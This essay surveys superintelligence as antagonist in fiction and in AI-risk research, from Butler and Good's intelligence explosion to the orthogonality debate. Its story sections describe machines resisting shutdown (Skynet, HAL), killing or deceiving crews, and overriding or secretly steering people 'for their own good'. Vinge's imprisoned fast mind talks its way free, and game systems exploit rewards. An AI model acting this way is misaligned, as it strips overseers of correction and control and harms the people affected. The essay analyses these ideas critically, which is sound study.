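# Superintelligence as an antagonist in fiction and in AI research: would its goals differ from ours, and could it be recognised or shut down?

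## What a superintelligence is, and how the idea passed between novelists and scientists

A superintelligence, also called an artificial superintelligence or ASI, is a hypothetical computer system that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual field. It is a familiar villain in science fiction, and Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, names HAL 9000, the malign spaceship computer in the film *2001*, as the most famous example. Mathematicians, statisticians and philosophers have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and some of them consider such a machine a real danger. Several of the early papers on the subject cite stories, and a novelist wrote one of the most influential.

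The definition requires a machine to outperform the best humans in "practically every" field, so a pocket calculator does not qualify. It beats any accountant at long division but cannot tell whether a client is hiding income. A superintelligence would do both better than the best accountant, and would also diagnose illness better than the best doctor. Earlier writers defined the threshold slightly differently. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reserves the word "superintelligence" for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers concedes that his definition assumes intelligence can be compared between systems,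 which not everyone accepts. Comparing performance field by field avoids most of that difficulty.

Whether such a machine would be dangerous depends largely on its goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final one. For a teenager who stacks shelves on Saturdays to pay for guitar lessons, playing the guitar is a final goal and earning wages is an instrumental one. If an aunt offered to pay for the lessons, the teenager would quit the job but keep playing the guitar.

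Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an example of misalignment. A bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and its owner may go bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machinery does exactly what the program specifies, but the program does not include the owner's goal of making money.

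Novelists and researchers have both asked three questions about superintelligence: would its goals differ from human goals, could people recognise it or tell that its goals differed from theirs, and could they still correct it, confine it or shut it down? The answer to one question need not settle the others. People can manage a machine with alien goals if they notice in time and can still shut it down, and even a machine that nobody can stop may do no harm if its goals match human ones. Recognition matters because people seldom switch off a machine that they believe is serving them well.

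### Fiction, scenario and argument

A novelist can answer all three questions however the plot requires, including what motive the machine has, because fiction makes no claim that its events will happen. A scenario is a story written to show how a real future event could unfold. Its author makes a modest claim about the world, so a reader may fairly object that one of the steps is implausible. An argument is a claim that a conclusion follows from stated premises. Chalmers gives a good reason for stating the premises explicitly, which is that readers can then see exactly what an opponent has to deny and what would follow from denying it.

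One of the earliest arguments about machine successors became a chapter of a novel, and folk tales later served as examples in the journal *Science*. But the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to keep fiction and research apart, and declared itself interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling".

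### Butler's letter, and Turing's use of it

On 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life. He argued that they had advanced, from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern*, much faster than animals and plants, and that their usefulness to people had shaped them as natural selection shapes living things. He concluded that people were creating their own successors by giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would be to them what intellect had been to the human race.

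Butler expected man to become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He thought the machines would treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. He still closed by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun. It is hard to judge how seriously he meant any of this, since in the same letter he claims that meat-eating has added to the happiness of farm animals.

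Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they could not reproduce without them. He saw that this dependence might not last. He noted that machinery already helped to make machinery, and allowed that machines might eventually acquire reproductive organs of their own, since it was in man's interest to develop them. The letter gives no other reason for machines to look after people once they can build their successors unaided.

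Butler then moved the argument into fiction, in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). He recalled in the preface to the revised edition that he had written the letter before any other part of the book, and he also records rewriting and enlarging it in 1865 for a paper called the *Reasoner*. In the novel it becomes *The Book of the Machines*, a treatise that the narrator quotes at length. Its imaginary writer begins with the young Earth, a hot ball with a slowly cooling crust, and says that an observer who knew no physical science would have thought it impossible for anything conscious to come out of such a cinder. The analogy undercuts the argument that machines will never have minds because present ones show no sign of one, but it gives no positive reason to expect that later ones will.

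Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies the modern computer, took up the novel in a talk for *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so that they would soon outstrip human powers. He therefore expected them at some stage "to take control, in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". (Wilks quotes another remark of his from 1951, that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.)

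Turing argues from premises about lifespan and communication, not from Butler's novel. He mentions Butler only to indicate what sort of outcome he has in mind, which may be why later writers could drop the reference. Muehlhauser (2012), in a chronology of early ideas about AI risk, quotes the same sentence but stops after "take control", so the reader doesn't learn that Turing was referring to a satire.

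### Wiener's fairy tales

Wiener also began from Butler. He complained that people had "pooh-poohed" the dangers of machines and contradicted Butler's prediction because they believed that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He countered with the example of a program that played checkers. It gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces or their mobility, and revised those weights based on the games it had won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Its designer had chosen the features but could no longer foresee its tactics, and Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines no longer had completely effective control over them.

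Wiener then argued that a switch is not enough, because the operator must also know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body. When a machine handles information faster than people can follow, they may learn too late that they should have turned it off.

Wiener then turned to stories. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener observed that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-charm in the library, he might have drowned before he found it. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a man with a wish-granting talisman asks for £200. An official from his son's factory comes to tell him that the machinery has killed his son, and that the company is sending £200 in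 consolation. Wiener wrote that such tales assume the agencies of magic are "literal-minded".

Wiener's argument does not depend on the magic in the stories of the apprentice and the paw, since the bottle factory illustrates the same point without it. His general premise was that when two agencies foreign to each other pursue a common purpose, and one has told the other only part of that purpose, the results will disappoint. If the machine also acts too fast for anyone to intervene, its makers must check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want. In his graver example, engineers would have to train a machine for nuclear war on war games. If the scoring rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

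None of these cases needs a superintelligence, only a machine that is fast and literal, and Wiener thought the human brain still far superior in the higher areas of logic. He compared cleverer future machines to slaves. Slaveholders want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, he argued, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He imagined a Greek philosopher who was enslaved by a less intelligent Roman and in practice ruled him. This comparison is weaker than the factory one, because the Greek had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, whereas a machine's goals come from the way people build and train it. The analogy works only if a machine would also end up with wishes that conflict with its owner's, so it does not settle whether a machine's goals would differ from ours.

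### Good's intelligence explosion

Wiener left open how a machine might pass from ordinary competence to something far beyond any human. Good (1959) first sketched an answer in the report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that a capable enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. It might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", a demand for what is now called alignment.

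The version of 1965 is the one that people quote. It has three steps:

1. People build a machine that far surpasses them in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine can design a better machine than people can.
3. The better machine is a better designer as well, so it can produce a still better one, and the process repeats. Good called this the "intelligence explosion".

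Good inferred that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The idea did owe something to fiction, where Chalmers finds forerunners of it, above all in John Campbell's 1932 short story "The Last Evolution".

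Both Chalmers and MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* omit the proviso, ending their quotation at the words "need ever make", which turns a conditional promise into an unconditional one. Good opened the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so in his account the machine would rescue humanity if it were docile and be a grave problem if it were not.

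The three steps show that a machine could design its successor, but it may not do so. Good knew this objection from fiction as well, and mentions a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one. Chalmers allows for it in a more careful version of the argument. He holds that there will be AI at human level, then AI beyond the cleverest human, then superintelligence, each "absent defeaters". By defeaters he means disaster, active prevention or disinclination, and the last would include a machine's refusal to build its replacement.

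The steps also don't settle how fast machines would improve. If every improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may be slow or level off. The *Superintelligence FAQ* describes one case in which machines go from slightly below a smart adult to far above Einstein within about a year, and another in which the whole climb from below human level takes days. A slower climb gives people more time to notice and correct a mistake. AI developers already use their own models in their work, which is a partial version of Good's loop with people still involved.

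### Vinge and the limits of a novelist's imagination

Vernor Vinge wrote science fiction and taught computer science at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The "singularity" of the title is the point at which existing models of the future stop working. The essay's source list shows how thoroughly fiction and science had mixed by then. Nine of its thirty entries are works of fiction, including three earlier attempts at the same theme by Vinge or his colleagues.

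He cites those three stories and a magazine column he wrote as evidence that recognition of the coming upheaval spread from the 1960s to the 1980s.

Vinge quotes Good's passage, including the proviso but not the sentences about science fiction. He complains that Good did not pursue the idea to its conclusion. Such a machine, he writes, would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison leaves out an important difference, since rabbits did not design people. Good's proviso rests on the hope that designers can shape their machine's goals, so Vinge would need to show that their influence fades.

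Vinge distinguishes between weak and strong superhumanity. Weak superhumanity is a human-level mind that runs very fast. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. In ten years of the prisoner's planning, the masters would get through about five minutes' worth of thought. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in kind. Vinge gives the example of a dog's mind run at enormous speed, and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence dealt only with the weak kind.

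Strong superintelligence is particularly hard to portray in fiction. Vinge reports that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate carefully from known technology, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most diligent extrapolations soon ended in something unknowable. A novelist can say that a character is cleverer than any human being, but has to invent that character's plans with a human brain, for human readers.

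## The motives that fiction gives the machine

A novelist who cannot invent a superhuman plan can still invent a motive, because a motive only has to make sense to readers. Most writers have given the machine a human motive, such as a slave's desire to rebel, a prisoner's hatred of his jailers or a soldier's impulse to shoot first. A few have given it a less human reason for doing harm, such as an instruction it follows too well.

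Six stories cover most of the range of motives. In each, the machine has a final goal, the goal has a source, and at some step the machine's pursuit of it hurts people. To judge which stories bear on real machines, it helps to ask whether the machine would still do what the plot requires if it had no feelings, only a goal and the competence to pursue it. A story in which a chess program captures a queen would pass this test, because the program can do that without disliking anyone, but one in which it sulks after losing would fail. A story that passes may still be far-fetched, but the objection that computers have no feelings doesn't apply to it.

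### Revolt against servitude: the Robots of *R.U.R.*

Karel Capek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923) is set in an island factory that mixes artificial workers in vats. It first appeared in Czech in 1920 and gave science fiction the word "robot", from *robota*, forced labour. Young Rossum, who designed the Robots, left out everything that did not help them work. A man wants to play the piano and go for walks, but Rossum thought a worker who only weaves or counts had no need of such wants. The factory's manager, Domin, demonstrates the result with his typist, a Robot named Sulla. She would let the staff cut her to pieces, and can say only that she would cease to move.

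Workers like Sulla have no reason to revolt. The Robots get one because Domin's wife, Helena, begs Dr Gall, the head of the physiological department, to give them souls. She hopes that if they were more like people, they would understand people and could not hate them. Gall cannot make souls, but over three years he secretly changes what he calls the "irritability" of a few hundred Robots. One of them, Radius, tells Helena that he wants no master, then that he wants to be master over people. When Gall examines him and threatens him with the stamping mill, Radius sweats with fear and his heart flutters.

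Gall's experiment gives the altered Robots their final goal, which is freedom at first and soon mastery. People come to harm when these few Robots lead the unaltered millions, whom governments have already armed and used as soldiers. The Robots' manifesto is an order to kill all mankind, spare the factories and then return to work.

On this account the motive fails the test, since Gall had to install the feelings before anything happened. But the characters disagree about the cause. Busman, the business manager, calculates that there is only one altered Robot for every million ordinary ones, and calls the alteration "of no consequence whatsoever". He blames the number of Robots and the customers who kept ordering more. That explains why the Robots could win, but not why they would want to fight. Radius gives another reason after the massacre. He says that slaughter and domination are necessary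 for anyone who wants to be human, and adds, "Read history." Helena had put him in the factory's library so that he could read everything. A machine could learn conquest from books and copy it without anger, so this explanation passes the test, although Capek gives it only a few lines.

The Robots also fall short in competence. Butler had expected machines to treat people kindly for as long as they needed people in order to reproduce. Capek's Robots are in that position, because they cannot make more of themselves without Rossum's formula, yet they kill everyone who has worked with it. Helena had burned the manuscript that morning. Eight million Robots die in the following year, and the rest expect to be extinct within twenty. Domin had counted on their dependence and planned to sail away with the manuscript and dictate terms. He did not consider that the Robots might attack before they understood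 what they would lose.

### Hatred: AM

In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the machine acts out of pure hatred. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each build a computer to fight the Third World War. The three computers become conscious and link themselves into one, which calls itself AM. It kills all of humanity except five people, whom it keeps alive underground for more than a century to torture them, making them eat worms and sending monsters after them. When one of the five, Ted, kills the other four out of mercy, AM turns him into a blob that can do no more harm and alters his sense of time so that he will suffer longer.

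AM's final goal is to make its captives suffer. Nobody gave it that goal, which Ellison explains by resentment. AM's makers gave it an immense mind but no use for that mind except war, so it could think but could not go anywhere or create anything.

AM fails the test because only part of this plot makes sense without the resentment. Each of the three computers had the task of destroying the other two countries, so once they merged they might have gone on to destroy all three without any feeling about it. But the torture makes no sense without resentment, because it wins no war and AM has to work to keep its victims alive. A machine could perhaps cause suffering without emotion if that happened to be its final goal, but then a reader would want to know who gave it that goal, and Ellison's only explanation is AM's hatred.

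### Self-defence: Skynet

Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, starts out much like AM, as a military system with control of nuclear weapons. In the first film (1984), a soldier from the future explains that it came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side. In the sequel (1991), the threat is that its operators, alarmed when it becomes self-aware, try to switch it off. Skynet responds by firing its missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian counterattack to destroy its enemies at home.

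The films never make Skynet's final goal entirely clear. It may want to survive for its own sake, or it may still be pursuing the task of defence that the military gave it. Either goal gives Skynet a reason to stop its operators from shutting it down, because a computer that is off can neither survive nor defend anything. Researchers argue that the same holds for almost any goal, which they call instrumental convergence. This part of the plot is consistent with their argument and doesn't require Skynet to feel fear.

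Self-awareness explains much less of the machine's hostility than the films suggest. The physicist David Deutsch expects any general artificial intelligence to be capable of self-awareness, but only because it could understand everything, including itself. That ability gives it no reason to turn murderous. The plot needs only a machine that can predict what its operators will do and has some way to stop them. The long war against the survivors is harder to justify, though even a machine without fear might calculate that anyone left alive could one day switch it off.

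### Conflicting orders: HAL 9000

HAL runs the spacecraft *Discovery One* in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). After it reports an apparently nonexistent fault in the ship's antenna, the astronauts Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, out of its hearing, and discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole, cuts off life support to the hibernating crew members, and locks Bowman outside the ship, telling him that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise.

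The film leaves HAL's reasons open. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote it with the director, Stanley Kubrick, offered an explanation in the accompanying novel and developed it in a sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). In the sequel HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, restarts the computer and discovers that its instructions contradicted one another. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. HAL's basic design requires it to process information accurately, "without distortion or concealment".
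2. For reasons of national security, officials order it to hide the true purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole.
3. HAL cannot satisfy both demands while the two men are awake and working with it.
4. If the crew are dead, HAL has nobody to deceive. It can keep the secret, report truthfully and carry on with the mission.

People gave HAL its final goals, and the harm comes at the fourth step. None of the steps requires anger or fear. In the novel the contradiction does drive HAL to paranoia, and in the film HAL tells Bowman it is afraid as he pulls out its memory modules. But the killings follow from the instructions alone, so HAL passes the test.

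It does need an unusual sort of competence. Most programs that receive contradictory demands stop or report an error. HAL looks for a change in the world that would make its demands compatible, and finds one that nobody had thought to rule out. In an early draft of the story, the computer was a robot named Socrates. When its designer told it to turn off the oxygen to two people in hibernation, it refused, citing Isaac Asimov's law that forbids robots to injure human beings. HAL has no such law, and it kills the crew members in hibernation.

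HAL also acts in self-defence, since it attacks after learning that the crew may disconnect it. The sequel suggests that staying switched on was only an instrumental goal. In it, HAL agrees to stay behind and be destroyed after Chandra truthfully explains that the humans cannot escape otherwise. Clarke published that scene fourteen years after the film, so it is evidence of how he came to understand the character, and someone who has seen only the film may reasonably think HAL is fighting for its life.

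### Protection carried too far: "With Folded Hands"

Unlike HAL, which malfunctions, the machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947) work perfectly. Mr Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town, finds a new shop full of sleek black "humanoids" that share a single brain on a distant planet. Their one rule, the Prime Directive, is "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm." They take over the town through free trials and legal paperwork. Within days they are driving the trucks and helping the police, and they politely ask Underhill to sign over all his property in exchange for their service.

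When Underhill drives through a stop light, a humanoid pulls him over and explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. The humanoids apply the same sensible-sounding reasoning to shaving, which might cut him, and to running a business, which worries him. When he asks for door knobs so he can get into his own bathroom, the humanoid replies that human beings have no need to open doors. The directive gives no weight to independence, so the slightest risk of a cut outweighs any satisfaction a man gets from shaving himself. A Kirkus review of a later reissue of *The Humanoids* describes the result as a world that forbids anything dangerous, exciting or new.

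The humanoids also fail their directive if a person remains unhappy under this regime. They therefore operate on the brains of people who resist, removing the impulse to rebel and the memory of having rebelled, as Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* recounts.

The goal came from Sledge, Underhill's well-meaning lodger. In the story, which Sam Moskowitz reprinted in the anthology *Doorway Into Time*, Sledge confesses that he wrote the Prime Directive. One of his physics papers had accidentally led to weapons that ruined his planet. He lost his faith in people and decided to build machines that no general or politician could misuse. He designed the system to protect itself from interference by "human selfishness or fanaticism", which also meant that nobody could correct it later. The humanoids eventually operate on Sledge too. He wakes up cheerful and believes that a brain tumour had made him imagine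 inventing them.

Williamson wrote the story after the atomic bombings of Japan, worried that technology developed "with the best intentions might have disastrous consequences in the long run", as quoted in azurecurve's *The Humanoid Touch*. His machines pass the test most clearly. Sledge remarks that they worked calmly in a radioactive wasteland because they had no emotions. They pursue the goal their designer gave them, and people come to harm when the machines put guarding them ahead of obeying them.

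### Benevolent rule: "The Evitable Conflict"

William Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, treats Williamson's story as an example of how science fiction writers comment on one another's earlier work. The obvious partner in this case is Asimov, whose robots had been obeying his Three Laws of Robotics since the early 1940s:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
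2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Troynovant finds Asimov's basic rules in Williamson's directive, except for self-preservation. The humanoids may also injure someone "to prevent greater injury to another", an exception missing from the First Law. Three years later, Asimov built a story on a similar exception.

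In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four huge computers, the Machines, plan the world's economy, and each obeys the Three Laws. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, worries about small errors, such as 20,000 tons of surplus steel and a canal in Mexico that is two months behind schedule. He suspects sabotage by a society that opposes the Machines. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, thinks the Machines are making the errors on purpose. In her view, they have extended the First Law from individual humans to humanity as a whole. Humanity would suffer if it lost the Machines, so they protect themselves by arranging minor failures that make their opponents lose their positions. The opponents cannot escape by ignoring instructions, because the Machines treat disobedience as data and allow for it in the next plan.

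The Machines' final goal is the good of humanity, which they derive from a rule their makers wrote to protect individuals. When the Machines begin to add up harms and weigh one person's loss against everyone's gain, a few people lose their jobs and humanity loses control of its future. The Machines pass the test because their plan requires arithmetic and much information, but no affection for people.

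It is less clear that they are antagonists. Byerley finds the situation horrible, while Calvin thinks it may be wonderful because there will be no more wars or depressions. The two disagree about whether steering people without their knowledge harms them if it leaves them better off. Calvin has to take the benefit on trust, since she admits that human beings cannot work out what the ultimate good of humanity would be. The defence computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) also imposes peace for humanity's own good, but it does so by killing people until the rest submit, and few readers would accept Calvin's argument in that case.

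### Why drama favours malice

Three of the six machines hurt people without malice, so writers can imagine such harm. Malice remains popular because it solves practical problems for storytellers.

An antagonist on stage or screen needs to be visible to the audience. Capek wrote for the stage, so actors had to play his Robots. Skynet is software and has no visible form, so the films give it human-shaped killers with metal skeletons. Critics have objected that such an advanced machine would choose a faster weapon than robot infantry, such as a disease. They are probably right, but the films need an enemy that the hero can physically fight.

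HAL's only face is a lens with a red and yellow glow, so the character depends on its voice. Kubrick first cast the actor Martin Balsam, decided that he sounded too colloquially American, and replaced him with Douglas Rain, whose accent was blander. Rain recorded the whole part in a day and a half, without seeing the rest of the script. His delivery is so calm and courteous that audiences listen for what lies behind it and imagine a personality, which isn't needed to explain HAL's behaviour in the account *2010* gives.

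The antagonist must also have some chance of losing. Some scholars expect that a real attempt by an AI to take over would succeed or fail quickly, which would leave little time for a plot to develop. Hollywood also usually needs the humans to win, however implausible the victory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the pull towards scenarios that make a good plot "good story bias". Hatred helps such a plot because it makes a powerful machine careless. AM keeps five people alive in order to hurt them, which gives Ted his one opportunity to thwart it. Ted also narrates the story, which he could not have done if AM had simply wanted people gone.

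In Williamson's "With Folded Hands", the humanoids defeat Underhill and Sledge completely, and the title refers to what is left for people to do afterwards. Kirkus Reviews finds his follow-up novel more hopeful.

### Malice and indifference

AI researchers complain that films have taught people to expect the wrong danger. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, has said that films such as *Terminator* do not fit what researchers understand about how AI systems are built. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known version of the complaint: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He compared people to ants living where a hydroelectric project is planned. The person in charge has nothing against ants, but if the dam floods an anthill, the ants drown. In the same way, a very capable machine might destroy people because they were in the way of something else it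 was doing.

The distinction also matters because each danger calls for a different precaution. If a machine hates people, it might help to treat it better or to make it more sympathetic to them, as Helena tries to do with the Robots. Neither would have saved the ants, who needed someone to check the plans for the dam before construction began and notice what was missing. The researchers also object that the film versions of *I, Robot* and *Bicentennial Man* never explain how robots programmed to serve people develop new goals.

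Some novelists described competent machines that do harm without malice before researchers did. Williamson published his story thirteen years before Wiener's warning about literal-minded machines. In *Teens in the Universe*, a 1974 Soviet film, robots whose job is to improve other robots decide to improve people too. They remove every trait that seems to prevent happiness, including the drive to reproduce, and the population dies out. In a 1990 survey of science fiction terms, the Polish literary scholar Antoni Smuszkiewicz drew particular attention to stories in which robots endanger people without rebelling or breaking the laws of robotics.

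An even older example comes at the end of *R.U.R.* A year after the massacre, the Robots tell Alquist, the last man alive, that they have mined a billion tons of coal, that nine million spindles are running day and night, and that they have no room left to store what they have made. Alquist asks whom it is all for. Wiener's bottle factory, which still has an owner but goes on producing bottles that nobody will buy, came forty years later.

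This reply works better for literal obedience than for indifference. The humanoids attend to Underhill's welfare every minute of the day, and HAL kills its crew because of its instructions about what to tell them and what to withhold. The people in these stories are central to the machine's instructions, whereas the ants do not appear in the plans for the dam. Fiction has fewer examples of such indifference, probably because a character whom the antagonist never notices has little to do. One draft of *2001* came close. In it, the computer, then named Athena, responds to Poole's death by announcing, "It will be necessary to replace him with a spare unit." The line is not in the film.

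## Would its goals differ from human goals?

Researchers who worry about superintelligence, unlike novelists, have to explain how a machine that people built for their own purposes would come to have an unwanted goal. Their argument has three premises:

1. Intelligence does not fix final goals, so a machine could be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost anything.
2. What people want is hard to state completely, so the goal they write down may leave out something they care about.
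3. Training rewards behaviour, so a system may acquire a goal that matches the intended one in training and differs from it elsewhere.

A superintelligence could therefore have goals its makers did not choose. The claim about intelligence implies only that a clever enough machine would not necessarily be good. The other two claims are that the makers may specify the wrong goal, or that they may specify the right one and the machine may learn something else.

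### Intelligence without any particular goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He named this claim the orthogonality thesis, after orthogonal axes on a graph, which are at right angles, so a point can be far along one and anywhere on the other. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. A satnav could use the same map and search method to find the quickest way home or the route that passes the most bakeries. A better search method would improve both routes without making the satnav favour either.

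Bostrom's examples are machines that count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible. He thinks it would be easier to build a machine with one of these goals than one with human values.

This is hard to accept partly because the only highly intelligent minds people know are human. Bostrom borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who noticed that the covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and apparently assumed that a giant insect would too. A real alien would have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its young, but a machine need not care about any of these. Anyone who reads Ellison's AM, which resents its confinement, as a forecast makes the same mistake as the artist.

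Bostrom acknowledges exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system cannot hold a complicated goal, and a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible in principle. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people move from this claim to the much stronger one that bad goals are likely, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. This criticism is fair against anyone who relies on orthogonality alone, because any argument that bad goals are likely has to rest on the other two premises.

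Current training methods give the thesis some practical support. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward they specify, even a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have found ways to collect points without playing the game properly, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely. Dung leaves open whether developers could also use almost any reward to produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence.

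### Would a cleverer machine see what is right?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They accept that the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. But they think a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control. This is the broad ability that people have, and it includes asking whether a task is worth doing. An adult playing chess with a young child, for example, may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

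Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the board. It might realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can look that far would not also consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go. If it can't look beyond the board, it isn't a threat. They conclude that the standard argument fails, although they accept that a badly designed instrumental system could still do great damage.

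The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. A machine that maximises paperclips might consider preserving ecosystems instead, but it would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would nearly always be its present one. Häggström describes one exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine converts to preserving ecosystems, and offers it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine would convert because that would lead to more paperclips.

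This answers the question about the Go program. A good planner would have a reason to rob a bank, because that could help it win, but no reason to give up Go. But the reply assumes that the machine has a definite final goal and measures everything against it. People often have no such goal, and some leave a career after thinking about what it is for. Häggström attributes this to confusion about what we want. Dung compares a machine's final goal to the drive to breathe or eat, which people don't revise either. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be that single-minded or as muddled as a person. If it were muddled, reflection might well change its goals, but Müller and Cannon would still need a reason to expect the new goals to suit people.

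Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Suppose they are right, that a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover these truths, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is moved to do it, a view known as moral internalism. A superintelligence would then discover that killing people is wrong and act accordingly. Häggström admits that this combination of views would defeat most of his reasoning, and calls it the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

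Realism and internalism each have substantial support among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65 per cent of these specialists accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent internalism. At most 41 per cent can therefore have held both views. Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

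Bostrom answers that a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral truths. That is hard to reconcile with the definition of a superintelligence, which should outperform people at moral philosophy too. Dung has a better answer because he assumes the machine has full moral understanding. He considers a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. By the same reasoning, a machine could write "killing is wrong" and then kill everyone, and internalists would conclude only that it had not meant the sentence in the full moral sense.

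Dung also discusses an argument from the philosopher Peter Railton that is harder to answer. Railton suggests that people learn to respond to the moral features of a situation and to its other features together, and that each kind of learning depends on the other. His evidence includes cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If machines learn in the same way, most superintelligences would respond to morality. Dung objects that moral ability is not the same as moral motivation. This shows that an amoral superintelligence is possible, which Railton doesn't deny, but not how common one would be.

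Even a perfectly moral machine might not be good for people. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that pleasure is the only thing of value. A superintelligence that acted on this would have reason to turn all available matter, human brains included, into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram.

### King Midas and the incomplete wish

In the Greek myth, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and then cannot eat because his food turns to gold too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the story to explain what can happen when a capable machine receives an incomplete goal. Midas valued food at least as much as gold, but it did not occur to him to exclude it from his wish.

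Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, describes the problem in general terms. If a machine controls *n* features of the world but its goal depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values in pursuing the best result for those *k*. For example, a city might give a planning system £100 million to divide between roads, buses and street trees, and ask it to make the average journey as short as possible. Here *n* is 3 and *k* is 2, because trees do not affect journey times. Money spent on trees cannot be spent on roads or buses, so the best plan spends nothing on trees, though a mediocre planner might leave them some money by mistake. The effect does not always occur, because the system would have no reason to touch the trees if they cost nothing.

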